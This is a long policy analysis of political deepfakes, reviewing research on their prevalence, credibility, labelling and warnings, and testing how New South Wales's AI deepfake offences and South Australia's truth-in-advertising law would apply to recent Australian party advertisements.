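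Databases of deepfakes are likely to overrepresent clumsy and obviously comic ones, because a fake that fools everyone goes unidentified and is not recorded.

Resemble AI, which sells AI voices and deepfake detection, gave Roth and Gotsis a separate count of 1,722 deepfake incidents worldwide in 2025, of which 453 were political. The company benefits if people think deepfakes are a large problem, but its newer figures do not show a surge. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that the company found 821 incidents in the first half of 2026, slightly fewer than half the 2025 total. That count came from news reports, so it also depends on what journalists chose to cover. Counting incidents gives little idea of scale, since these 821 involved about 3.46 million images, videos and audio files.

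None of these totals measures how likely a given election is to attract deepfakes, but *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings*, from the American policy organisation GMF, gives a better indication. GMF tracked 133 deepfakes in 30 countries and found what it considered a significant deepfake campaign in 39 per cent of the elections held since autumn 2023. Audio, which can be especially hard to disprove, featured in 69 per cent of the cases.

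### What most political deepfakes try to do

The fake resignation or confession that worries lawmakers is not typical. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, carried out the analysis of 70 deepfakes from the 2024 American presidential election that Roth and Gotsis cite. They took the sample from the Purdue database and classified each deepfake by whether it was realistic and whether it flattered or attacked its subject:

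| | Flattering | Attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Unrealistic | 43.5% | 34.8% |

The unrealistic images, 78.3 per cent of the total, included some that showed candidates as superheroes and opponents as film villains. These images probably did not rely on deception, but the researchers assessed only how they looked and did not test whether anyone believed them.

A law aimed at deceit, such as South Australia's section 113, would not cover most of this material, which is an advantage if the purpose is to protect voters from false beliefs. But material that deceives nobody can still influence people. Some of Donald Trump's supporters shared AI images of P'Nut, a pet squirrel whose killing by officials had become a symbol of government overreach. These images could make voters feel warmer towards Trump even if nobody believed they were real. A test of truth could not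 address that effect, and a law that tried to would have to regulate sentiment.

Only about eight of the 70 deepfakes were realistic attacks. A law can still be worth having if it addresses only a small number of harmful cases, as laws against bribing voters do. Wack and colleagues also found that people using newer tools were no more likely to make realistic attacks than people using traditional editing. This counts against the idea that AI had transformed political deceit by 2024.

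The proportions may have changed since, and some deepfakes have come from established campaigns. In the 2025 race for mayor of New York, Andrew Cuomo's team published realistic deepfakes attacking his opponent, Zohran Mamdani, and others showing Cuomo doing various jobs around the city. In Georgia, the campaign of the Senate candidate Mike Collins ran a video in which a fake Jon Ossoff, the sitting senator, says he has only ever seen a farm on Instagram, The Express Tribune reported.

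### Whether people believe them more than other lies

People are bad at spotting deepfakes. In a British experiment described in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih 2024), only 21.6 per cent of participants picked the deepfake out of five videos, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

But voters may be just as likely to believe a false leaflet as a fake video. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found that deepfakes were about as credible as misinformation in text or audio. This supports the petitioners' view that the law should not depend on the method used to mislead voters.

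By contrast, Viorela Dan (2025) found that fake videos harmed people's attitudes and feelings towards a politician and made them less willing to vote for him or her, but fake text did not. In the experiment, reported in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan showed 2,085 people false material, some of it video and some only text, suggesting that an innocent politician was involved in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. Dan calls the reputational damage "substantial" in the abstract but gives no effect sizes there, so it is hard to judge how many votes a politician might lose because of such a fake.

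Dan also compared deepfakes with "cheapfakes", made with conventional editing, and found they did similar damage. The New South Wales ban covers only material generated or significantly altered by AI. If Dan is right, Parliament had good reason to treat video differently from leaflets, but little reason to treat AI video differently from other fake video. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) add in *Beyond Credibility* that other kinds of visual disinformation are more common than deepfakes.

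An Irish experiment falls between these results. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that deepfakes made by an undergraduate student reduced viewers' willingness to vote for the politicians shown, but did not consistently do more harm than the same claims in plain text. The experiment shows that an amateur can make an effective fake, which supports the claim that AI has made deception easier, though not necessarily more persuasive.

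These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Barari and colleagues measured whether people found the material credible, while Dan measured what they thought of the politician afterwards. The type of claim may also matter, since a sex scandal is more vivid on film, but people can understand a new tax from a leaflet. That would make video most dangerous in personal attacks, but researchers would need to test the same kinds of claim in video and text to be sure.

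### Damage without belief

A deepfake can hurt a politician even if viewers suspect it is fake. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and his colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democrat, appear to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give an extreme speech against immigration.

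Viewers in both countries found the fakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinion of the politicians still fell. It fell most among the politicians' supporters, because people who already disliked Pelosi or Buma had a low opinion of them to begin with. The fakes did not change people's political views. Americans who watched the Pelosi video, for example, were no more sympathetic to the riot. Opinions of the politicians had mostly recovered by the end of the week.

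Hameleers also tested fact checks, which made people even less likely to believe the video but did not repair the politician's reputation. In Dan's experiment, by contrast, a journalist's fact check greatly reduced the harm and sometimes removed it. One possible explanation is that Dan's fakes alleged specific misconduct, which a fact check could refute, while most of Hameleers's viewers already doubted the video, which left little to correct. If so, a retraction of the kind South Australia's commissioner can request would work better against a false accusation of bribery than against a grotesque video that few viewers believed.

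The fakes in this experiment had small visual glitches and used voice actors, because AI voices were worse in 2021. Better technology would presumably make people more likely to believe the videos. The effect on reputations is harder to predict, because in a 2024 study that Roth and Gotsis cite, implausible deepfakes did more harm than plausible ones.

### Why no election result has turned on a proven deepfake

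Nobody has shown that a deepfake decided an election. The Australian Electoral Commission has said there is no evidence that AI in election communication decided any result, though it finds the impact "hard to quantify". Roth and Gotsis also cite Labuz and Nehring, who examined deepfakes reported in 11 countries that held elections or had campaigns under way in 2023. They found no decisive effect, but added that this "does not mean no effect at all".

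That caution is justified, because even an election-changing effect could be too small to measure. The seat of Ryde was decided by 54 votes in 2023, so 28 people switching from the winner to the runner-up would have changed the result. In an average seat of about 59,000 voters, that is roughly one voter in 2,100. An ordinary opinion poll has a margin of error of several percentage points and could not detect so small a change. Researchers would also need to know who had seen the deepfake and how those people would otherwise have voted.

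Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers choose at random who sees the fake. But they usually measure opinions minutes later, without the news reports, denials and rival advertisements of a real campaign. If the damage fades within a week, as Hameleers found, a deepfake published in January would probably lose a candidate few votes in March. One published two days before the election, within the period the New South Wales ban covers, could lose the candidate more.

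In the best-known American case, a robocall in January 2024 used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to urge people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's presidential primary. Election officials testified that it had no discernible impact on turnout, according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy*. But if the call had kept a few hundred people at home, the turnout figures would probably not have shown it. Similarly, Catherine Connolly won the Irish presidency despite a fake report that she had withdrawn, but the report may still have lost her some votes.

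Some people make deepfakes for reasons other than changing voters' preferences. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that people misused AI in 2025 elections to try to reduce turnout and to run financial scams. A fake that keeps voters at home could affect a result even if it changes nobody's opinion of a party.

### Whether an AI label reduces belief

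The software company Adobe surveyed 1,010 Australians before the 2025 federal election and found that 78 per cent wanted stricter rules requiring clear labels on AI-generated political content. Experiments suggest that labels help, but not very much.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw a social media post, with or without a label, containing a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online. On average, labels reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

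How much a label reduced belief depended on its wording. In the first experiment, a label saying only that AI had generated the image reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, about half as much as one calling the image manipulated. With the AI label, the average viewer believed the claim about as strongly as someone at the 44th percentile of those who saw no label. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people reduced belief the most, by 0.34 standard deviations. Labels that mentioned only AI also had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

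Section 189B of the New South Wales act requires the weaker kind of label, which states that the material is digitally generated. Parliament had a reason to require a mild label. The section also applies to harmless material, such as a party's picture of an imaginary park, and it would be unfair to warn that such a picture could mislead people.

AI labels may not change how persuasive written arguments are. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* reports an experiment in which 92 per cent of participants believed the label but found the message just as persuasive. This makes sense because a policy argument is no worse if a machine wrote it, whereas a picture persuades people partly by seeming to prove that something happened.

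### Whether people remain influenced after a warning

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 673 participants in total, on whether people ignore a video once they know it is fake. In the first two, participants watched a fictional council official, John Carter, appear to confess in a bar to taking a bribe. In the third, they watched a vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the first two experiments, a control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession.

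The researchers then asked whether the person was guilty, and why. The table gives the share who thought so because of the video.

| Video | No warning | Warned that it was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, experiment 1 | Not tested | 53.3% |
| Deepfake, experiment 2 | 86.5% | 47.1% |
| Deepfake, experiment 3 | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Genuine video, experiment 2 | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Genuine video, experiment 3 | 83.3% | 78.9% |
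| Confession drowned out, experiment 1 | 12.0% | Not tested |
| Confession drowned out, experiment 2 | 10.4% | Not tested |

The warning helped, but about half of those who received it still relied on the fake confession. Some did not believe the warning. Yet among people in the first experiment who accepted that the video was fake, 53.8 per cent still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

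Carter does not exist, so participants had to treat the experiment as a story, and some may have assumed the video was a clue to what had happened in it. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule out this more charitable explanation for the participants' answers. The groups were also small, with only 34 people in the warned deepfake group of the second experiment. Voters would know more about a real premier and have other evidence to consider.

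A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), produced a similar result. The team, led by researchers at the University of Western Australia, ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake video of a witness naming a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and probably false reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video.

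In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. The video still influenced viewers who received both the warning and this information about half as much as those who received no warning and heard that she was a respected doctor. Spearing and colleagues suggest that this is because people dislike gaps in a story, and viewers had no other suspect to replace the driver the fake witness had named. A candidate who can explain what really happened may therefore do better than one who only says that a video is fake.

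Participants in this study had to look at the warning for at least five seconds before the video began. Someone scrolling on a phone is unlikely to look at an AI label for that long. A spoken label at the end of an advertisement, which New South Wales appears to allow, would come after viewers had already formed an impression.

### Unlabelled fakes and the American elections of 2026

Labels on some fakes could make the others more believable, because voters who are used to seeing AI labels may assume that a video without one is genuine. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. Spearing and colleagues cite research that has found it, but also studies in which warnings made people more suspicious of both true and false content. Their own participants saw only one deepfake each, so the experiments could not show which effect labels have.

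The effect would be most harmful where many AI advertisements have no label, as in the United States elections of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track American political advertising, had counted at least 164 AI advertisements by early September, with more than $80 million spent on them, according to its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). By mid-October the count was 220 and the spending $137 million, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

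*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of the AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI. A voter who took a missing label as a sign of authenticity would have been wrong about most of these videos. The project's count came before election day, so the final share could differ. It also included advertisements that AI had only enhanced, many of which would not have been deepfakes.

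Campaigns that left out a label were not necessarily breaking the law. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the missing labels to differences between state laws. New South Wales will have one rule for the whole state, so its parties should do better at labelling, at least once the writ is issued. Voters who have heard about the new law may not know when it starts to apply.

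### When people doubt genuine recordings

In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described the liar's dividend, which they thought dishonest politicians could gain in two ways. A politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, or publish a deepfake that seems to contradict an accusation, for example by creating a false alibi.

Falsely calling a genuine recording a deepfake may persuade some viewers, but most people in Clark and Lewandowsky's second and third experiments still believed the genuine confessions. In the second experiment, some participants were told that the genuine video of John Carter was a deepfake, and the share who relied on it to find him guilty fell from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. In the third, the same false claim about the vegan influencer's video made little difference, and the small drop could have been due to chance.

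A politician's denial is obviously self-interested, whereas the experimenters' warning seemed to come from a social media platform with no stake in the matter. But politicians have supporters who want to believe them. Barari and colleagues found that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a leading member of their own party in a scandal. The liar's dividend is therefore likely to be largest among a politician's own voters, whose support matters most after a scandal.

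Roth and Gotsis found only 13 entries in the Purdue database in which someone had falsely called genuine material a deepfake, compared with 2,201 actual deepfakes. Such false claims are probably harder to find, because a journalist must first establish that the recording is real.

There is also weaker evidence of a general loss of trust. A British study of the 2024 elections in the United Kingdom and Europe found that deepfakes and automated accounts had confused people about which election information was authentic. In Adobe's survey, 86 per cent of Australians thought AI had made it harder to tell whether digital content was real, and 77 per cent believed political deepfakes had increased in the previous three months. Most of them had no way of knowing whether deepfakes had increased, so their answers are evidence of how worried people are. That worry may be enough on its own to make a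 false denial plausible.

### Teaching people to spot deepfakes

Public education seems an attractive alternative to a ban because it doesn't restrict anyone's speech. In a 2025 study that Roth and Gotsis describe, researchers gave a third of the participants written information about deepfakes. Another third played a game in which they had to identify deepfakes, and the rest received no training. Everyone then saw one of two deepfakes. Both kinds of training led participants to find the deepfake less credible and made them more aware of the problem and more interested in learning about it.

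The result is encouraging, but nobody in the study watched a genuine video, so it is unclear whether the training taught people to recognise fakes or made them suspicious of any video. Such general suspicion would help dishonest politicians in an election.

Other experiments give reason to worry about this. Clark and Lewandowsky warned some participants that deepfakes exist, without mentioning the video they were about to see. The warning did not make them more likely to identify the deepfake, but it made them less sure that Carter was guilty, even when his confession was genuine. The researchers recommend avoiding general warnings. Hameleers found that tips on questioning news sources had almost no effect.

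Australian electoral authorities already run general campaigns. The Australian Electoral Commission started "Stop and Consider" before the 2019 federal election and added material on AI in 2025. The NSW Electoral Commission ran its own version in 2023. Advice to check a source before sharing a post is sensible and may do less harm than a bare warning about deepfakes. Researchers could test this by showing people genuine and fake videos after they have seen the campaign.

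Checking particular videos avoids much of the risk. Factchequeado, an American fact-checking network for Latino communities, lets people send suspicious posts to a WhatsApp chatbot for its staff to check. Its chief executive, Laura Zommer, tells voters to keep looking for signs of fakery but not to rely entirely on their own ability to spot them, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). The NSW Electoral Commission would have to be certain a video was fake before warning voters about it, because a mistaken warning about a genuine recording would give a politician official backing to dismiss it as fake.

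## How the laws would apply to AI-made advertisements Australian parties have published

On the morning of the Assembly's debate, Browne listed AI advertisements from Victoria, Tasmania and Canberra as reasons for New South Wales to adopt a truth in political advertising law. These advertisements support the petitioners' case only if the deepfake ban of March 2026 does not cover them and the wider law would.

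None of the advertisements ran in New South Wales, so this analysis assumes that a party there had published the same material. In New South Wales, section 189A bans deepfakes of real people, and section 189B requires an AI label on realistic invented people, events and places. The alternative is section 113 of South Australia's *Electoral Act*, the obvious model for the petitioners' law. No New South Wales court has ruled on any of these cases or interpreted the new offences, so the answers rest on a reading of the statutes, and a judge could disagree with several of them.

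### What the parties published

Victoria's election was due on 28 November 2026, and at least three parties used AI in their campaigns. One Nation launched its campaign at Crown, a casino complex in Melbourne, on the weekend of 3–4 October. *Inside One Nation's Extreme, AI-Fuelled Campaign Launch* (Dib, 2026) describes an AI-generated montage about various racial minorities. Browne's article in The Point quotes a description of the video as a "collection of racist tropes".

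By 5 November, Labor had published a Halloween-themed advertisement featuring the Liberal opposition leader, Jess Wilson, and One Nation's Warren Pickering, supposedly threatening to "Americanise" the health system. The Liberals ran a series of deepfake advertisements based on rumours that the Labor premier, Ben Carroll, sometimes naps during the workday.

Tasmania's Liberal premier, Jeremy Rockliff, wrongly claimed that a public school was removing "all references to Christmas" from its end-of-year celebrations. In October 2026 one of his ministers, Eric Abetz, published an AI video of a sad child who had practised the part of a shepherd before the school cancelled the nativity play. When critics said the scene was made up, Abetz published a deepfake of himself playing basketball.

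Browne's oldest example is from the ACT election of October 2024. The Canberra Liberals released an entirely AI-made advertisement that included a deepfake of Andrew Barr, the Labor chief minister.

Browne gives each case only a sentence or two. He does not say whether any of the advertisements had an AI label or whether an electoral commission acted against them. He chose the cases to show that politicians had been reckless, so they may not be typical of how parties use AI.

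Some political fakes come from outside the parties. In September 2026, Summers examined a set of fake videos for the news agency AAP in *Fake parliament clips stir up concern over contentious policies*. In one, a woman who appears to be a member of parliament asks whether Australia should cancel drivers' licences after the age of 60. Neither she nor the man nodding beside her is a federal politician, and the question does not appear in Hansard. The Facebook account that posted the video had posted dozens of similar clips. AAP rated them false, but many commenters seemed to believe them, including one who asked, "Are you people serious?"

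The last two test cases are hypothetical and do not involve AI. In one, Party Y prints a leaflet stating that "Party X will introduce a death tax", although Party X has no such plan. In the other, a caller pretending to conduct a survey asks voters whether they would still support a candidate if they learned that she had misused public money.

### The two kinds of law side by side

The last two columns of the table assume that someone published the material in New South Wales during the election period, whatever the real date.

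| Case | Published in the equivalent of the election period? | Real person doing what they did not do? | Would it look real? | AI label? | Cartoon? | New South Wales AI offences | South Australia's section 113 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll napping | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Not reported | Unclear | Probably banned | Banned only if it presents a false rumour as fact |
| Labor's Halloween advertisement | No | Yes | Unclear | Not reported | Possibly | Probably banned, unless it is a cartoon | Probably lawful |
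| One Nation's montage | No | Apparently not | Unclear | Not reported | Unclear | Lawful, with a label if realistic | Probably lawful |
| Abetz's nativity video | No | Apparently not | Probably | Not reported | Probably not | Lawful with a label | Possibly banned |
| Canberra Liberals' Barr advertisement | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Not reported | Unclear | Probably banned | Depends on what it claimed |
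| Fake parliamentary clips | No | No | Yes, to many viewers | Not reported | No | Probably lawful with a label | Probably lawful |
| False tax leaflet | Assumed | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Lawful | Banned |
| Misleading telephone poll | Assumed | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Lawful | Probably lawful |

Section 113 bans some material that New South Wales allows, including the tax leaflet, but most of Browne's examples are not in that category. The deepfake ban probably covers three of the five party advertisements, those showing Carroll, Barr, and Wilson with Pickering, and it is not certain that section 113 would ban any of those three. Abetz's video is the only one of the five for which a truth in political advertising law would clearly add something.

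Both laws would cover a deepfake that contains a specific false claim, such as a realistic video of Chris Minns announcing a death tax that Labor is not planning. Neither law is likely to stop the telephone poll, or a montage of racist images that makes no factual claim and is either labelled or obviously unreal.

### Most of them appeared too early

If New South Wales follows its 2023 timetable, the writ will be issued 19 days before the vote. On that timetable, a ban in Victoria would have begun on 9 November. One Nation showed its montage eight weeks before the election, and Labor's Halloween advertisement was out at least four days before the ban would have started. Labor had started its official campaign on 25 October, according to The Queenslander's *Health, crime in frame as rivals sharpen election sells* (2026). A New South Wales party that started its campaign equally early could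 campaign officially for 15 days before the ban applied to its deepfakes.

Section 113 applies all year, which favours the petitioners' model. But an advertisement must contain matter "calculated to affect the result of an election", and that would be harder to prove against Abetz, who posted his video when no Tasmanian election appears to have been close. New South Wales could also change when its deepfake ban applies without passing a truth in political advertising law. The ban could start on 1 October, when the cap on campaign spending begins, or apply all year, as South Australia's appears to do.

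### What counts as something the premier did not do

The Carroll advertisement raises a problem with section 189A that Parliament may not have expected. The section applies if a simulated person performs an act "that the real person did not perform". Suppose an AI video shows a premier asleep at his desk. If the "act" is that particular nap, the prosecution need only show that AI made the scene, but if it is napping at work in general, the prosecution has to prove that the premier has never done it.

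The first reading is better. The government wanted a ban that did not depend on whether a political accusation was true, and the second reading would require a court to examine the premier's sleeping habits. It would also let a party fake any scene that resembled something its opponent had once done. But the section carries a possible prison term, and courts sometimes resolve ambiguities in criminal law in favour of the accused. Parliament could remove the doubt by amending the section to refer to an event that did not happen.

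A defendant might also argue that sleeping is not an "act". That argument is weaker, because a video of a premier asleep in his office shows him behaving in a way he did not.

If the advertisement stated as fact the rumour that Carroll sleeps through meetings, an electoral commissioner applying section 113 would have to find out whether it was true. As with a secret tax plan, Carroll could hardly prove that the naps had never happened. If the advertisement only made fun of the rumour, it might not state a fact. The commissioner would also have to decide whether an occasional nap was important enough to mislead voters "to a material extent". The deepfake ban would be much easier to apply, at least on the first reading.

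### A threat nobody made

Whether section 189A would ban Labor's Halloween advertisement depends more on how the advertisement looked and sounded. If it showed lifelike versions of Wilson and Pickering making threats they never made, the section would probably ban it. The ban would apply even if ghosts and pumpkins made the joke obvious, because the section has no general exemption for satire.

If the advertisement looked like an animated film, Labor could rely on the exclusion for "a cartoon or animated drawing". The Act does not define either term, but a flat, hand-drawn style would presumably qualify. A computer-generated figure with Wilson's face and a vampire's teeth is harder to classify, since it is animated but nobody drew it. AI tools can produce almost any style, so a party could choose one a little more cartoonish than a photograph and argue that the advertisement was exempt.

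Section 113 is less likely to apply, because whether a policy would "Americanise" hospitals is mostly a matter of opinion and what Wilson would do in government is a prediction. The Halloween advertisement could still breach the section if viewers took it as a genuine recording of Wilson, since it would then make a false claim about what she had said. The only complaint that the ACT commission upheld in 2024 was similar, as it concerned words that Labor had wrongly attributed to Leanne Castley. The argument for a breach weakens as the joke becomes more obvious, but the joke makes little difference under section 189A.

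### Invented children, politicians and voters

Abetz's video supports the petitioners' case better than Browne's other examples. The child appears to be invented, so section 189A would not apply. Section 189B would require an AI label if a reasonable person would take the child or the scene for real, but viewers would learn from the label only that AI had made the video, not that the school had kept Christmas in its celebrations.

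A truth in political advertising law deals with that second falsehood. To check whether a particular school cancelled a nativity play, someone need only ask the principal or look at the programme. Abetz could reply that the child was a dramatisation, but an invented character can still convey a false claim about a real school. Trusting the premier would be no defence, because Abetz decided the content himself.

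He might have a better defence if he said that a minister's social media post is not an "advertisement", a point parties in South Australia have already argued over. He could also say that the post was about a school and not calculated to affect an election. Even if both defences failed, section 113 would not cover Rockliff's original claim if he had made it in an interview or speech.

The fake parliamentary clips are set in the federal parliament, but the one about drivers' licences and another about raising the highway speed limit to 150 kilometres an hour concern matters that states control. A clip that made older drivers fear losing their licences could influence a vote in a state election, so it would probably count as electoral material and need a label under section 189B.

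The clips contain errors that a careful viewer could notice. The woman stands by the green benches of the House of Representatives, while the man sits on a red bench like those in the Senate, and the letters on her desk spell "AUSTLIM". But "a reasonable person" may not know that the Senate's benches are red, and the comments show that many people missed these signs.

Section 113 fits the clips poorly. Summers attributes them to Facebook spammers, who probably wanted clicks and comments rather than a particular election result. Each clip also contains a question and ends with "What do you think about this?" The clips do imply one false claim, that a member of parliament raised the subject, but this would matter only if a commissioner treated a spammer's post as an electoral advertisement.

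Similar fakes have shown ordinary voters. Summers's *AI-generated protesters passed off as real Australians* examined AI videos of people protesting about benefit fraud, halal meat and sharia law. Atkinson (2026), in *AI errors reveal fake 'vox pop' interviews*, found that a Facebook page called Land of Oz had posted AI-made street interviews about politics, including one in which an invented voter praises the prime minister. Section 113 would allow the praise because it is only an opinion, but the video misleads viewers by suggesting that a real person holds it. Section 189B covers that deception, though the commission would have to find whoever runs the page to enforce it.

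One Nation's montage also seems to have depicted invented people. If they looked real, the party would have needed an AI label in New South Wales but could still have shown the same images. Section 113 would apply only if the video contained a checkable claim, such as a false crime figure for a particular group. Neither law is designed to stop a party from suggesting that a minority is dangerous through its choice of pictures alone.

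### A deepfake that ran under a truth law

The Barr advertisement comes closest to a real test, because the ACT's ban on misleading electoral advertisements was in force when the Canberra Liberals published it. The territory's commission upheld only the Castley complaint, so it found no breach by the Liberals. Either nobody complained about the Barr deepfake or the complaint failed.

The first explanation is more likely. Fenwicke reported that the commission told the later inquiry it would have had no recourse if people had raised concerns about AI, which suggests that they had not. A breach is still possible, since Browne does not say what the fake Barr did or said. But the case shows that a truth in political advertising law does not stop a party from using a deepfake of its main opponent. If Parliament objects to the use of a politician's face and voice, whatever the message, it needs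 a separate rule.

In New South Wales, section 189A would probably have banned the advertisement during the election period unless Barr had consented. The Canberra Liberals could have avoided the ban by hiring an actor and a voice mimic. They used a mimic in the same campaign, but it is unclear whether they used one in this advertisement.

### Consent

The consent defence is simple when a politician refuses to appear in an opponent's video, but ticket conditions like those for One Nation's launch could complicate it. According to Dib, those conditions gave the party a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use each guest's face and voice in its political advertising. A party in New South Wales might claim that such a condition was written consent to a deepfake of a guest praising a policy she had never heard of.

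A court should be reluctant to accept this argument. Someone who agrees to be filmed at a party launch would expect to appear in crowd footage, not in an AI-made video saying things she never said. The defence also fails if the party obtained consent by deception, and burying a condition in six pages of rules about stink bombs and eggs might come close to that. But section 189A does not expressly require a person to approve the particular video, so a party could still make the argument.

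Abetz's basketball video is easier to assess because he obviously agreed to it, although in New South Wales a careful politician would put that consent in writing. The video might still need a label under section 189B, where consent is not a defence, unless he plays so well in it that a reasonable person would not believe it was real.

Candidates can also use AI to look better. Williams (2026) reports in *Right-wing candidate used fake AI portraits in council campaign* on portraits from a council by-election in Melbourne. Detection software classified the portraits as AI-generated or AI-edited with 96 to 99 per cent confidence, but gave a 2024 photograph of the same candidate only a 1 per cent likelihood. Such software makes mistakes, so the result is not proof.

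If a state candidate in New South Wales published such a portrait, neither kind of law would clearly apply. The candidate could consent to it under section 189A. A flattering version of a real person is arguably not a "digitally created person" under section 189B. A portrait also would not be a statement of fact under section 113. The portrait might still win votes. Rodrigo Praino, a politics professor at Flinders University, told Williams that good looks help candidates, especially when voters know little about them.

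### The leaflet and the telephone call

The tax leaflet involves no AI, so only section 113 applies to it. It is less clear whether either law covers the telephone poll, because a question may not count as a statement of fact. If the caller said, "As you may know, she misused public money," that would be a statement of fact, and section 113 might cover it if the call counted as an advertisement.

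The New South Wales law could apply to such a call if the campaign used AI. A synthetic voice that sounded like a real interviewer would be a digitally created person whom voters would think was real, so section 189B would require a spoken label. The campaign could comply by announcing that the voice was AI-generated and still ask the same misleading question. If it cloned a real politician's voice without consent, section 189A would probably ban the call.

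### Jokes, insults and aliens

In July 2024 Queensland's Liberal National Party posted a TikTok video of the state's Labor premier, Steven Miles, dancing. The party labelled it as AI, according to SBS's *Fake video of the Queensland premier dancing*. The caption criticised Miles for posting videos during a cost-of-living crisis, and the joke referred to a real video of him making a sandwich. Miles called the use of such material "appalling". The New Daily (2024) reported that his federal Labor colleagues had posted a video of Peter Dutton in the same format a month earlier.

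The Australia Institute's *Queensland deepfake underscores need for truth in political advertising laws* used the Miles video to argue for the kind of law the New South Wales petitioners now want. It is a poor example. Miles had posted the sandwich video, so the criticism had a factual basis. The label made voters unlikely to believe he had danced, and few would have changed their minds if they had believed it. Section 113 would almost certainly allow the video. The New South Wales ban would cover it during an election period despite the label, which shows why satirists have reason to worry about section 189A.

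The same is true of an older deepfake that Roth and Gotsis describe, from the 2020 Queensland election. In it, the premier, Annastacia Palaszczuk, appeared to say that the state had "massive debt" and "huge unemployment". Its defenders called it satire because it was clearly marked as a deepfake. Section 113 would probably not apply, because "massive" and "huge" are opinions and viewers could tell from the marking that Palaszczuk had not expressed them. Section 189A would apply if speaking counts as an act.

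Parties care more about labels on AI material when the material targets them. In the review of its 2025 federal victory, Labor complained that opponents had used AI to spread disinformation, including unlabelled videos and images, according to Michael West Media's *The election campaign threat that has parties worried* (2026). Federal law did not require them to label AI material. The AEC tells campaigners in *AI & elections* that disclosing AI use is voluntary and that a deepfake's legality depends on its content.

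Some AI material insults a politician but isn't presented as showing a real event. Puresource News reported that a truck drove around Melbourne for several weeks with AI-generated images of Jacinta Allan, then premier of Victoria, in a black pointed hat above the words "ditch the witch". Section 113 would allow the slogan because it is abuse, not a statement of fact. Section 189A might not allow the images, because they purported to show Allan and the section does not require them to look real. The case would depend on whether wearing a hat is "performing an act". If it is, the images would be unlawful, but the same billboard would be lawful if someone had added the hat by hand, which would be an odd result.

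Both laws clearly allow imagery that is unreal and depicts nobody in particular. The Nightly's *AI-generated aliens and TikTok trends* reported that AI-generated aliens helped promote a party's message in the 2025 federal campaign. No reasonable person would think the aliens were real, so section 189B would not require a label. Section 113 would apply only if an alien made a false statement of fact about a subject such as tax.
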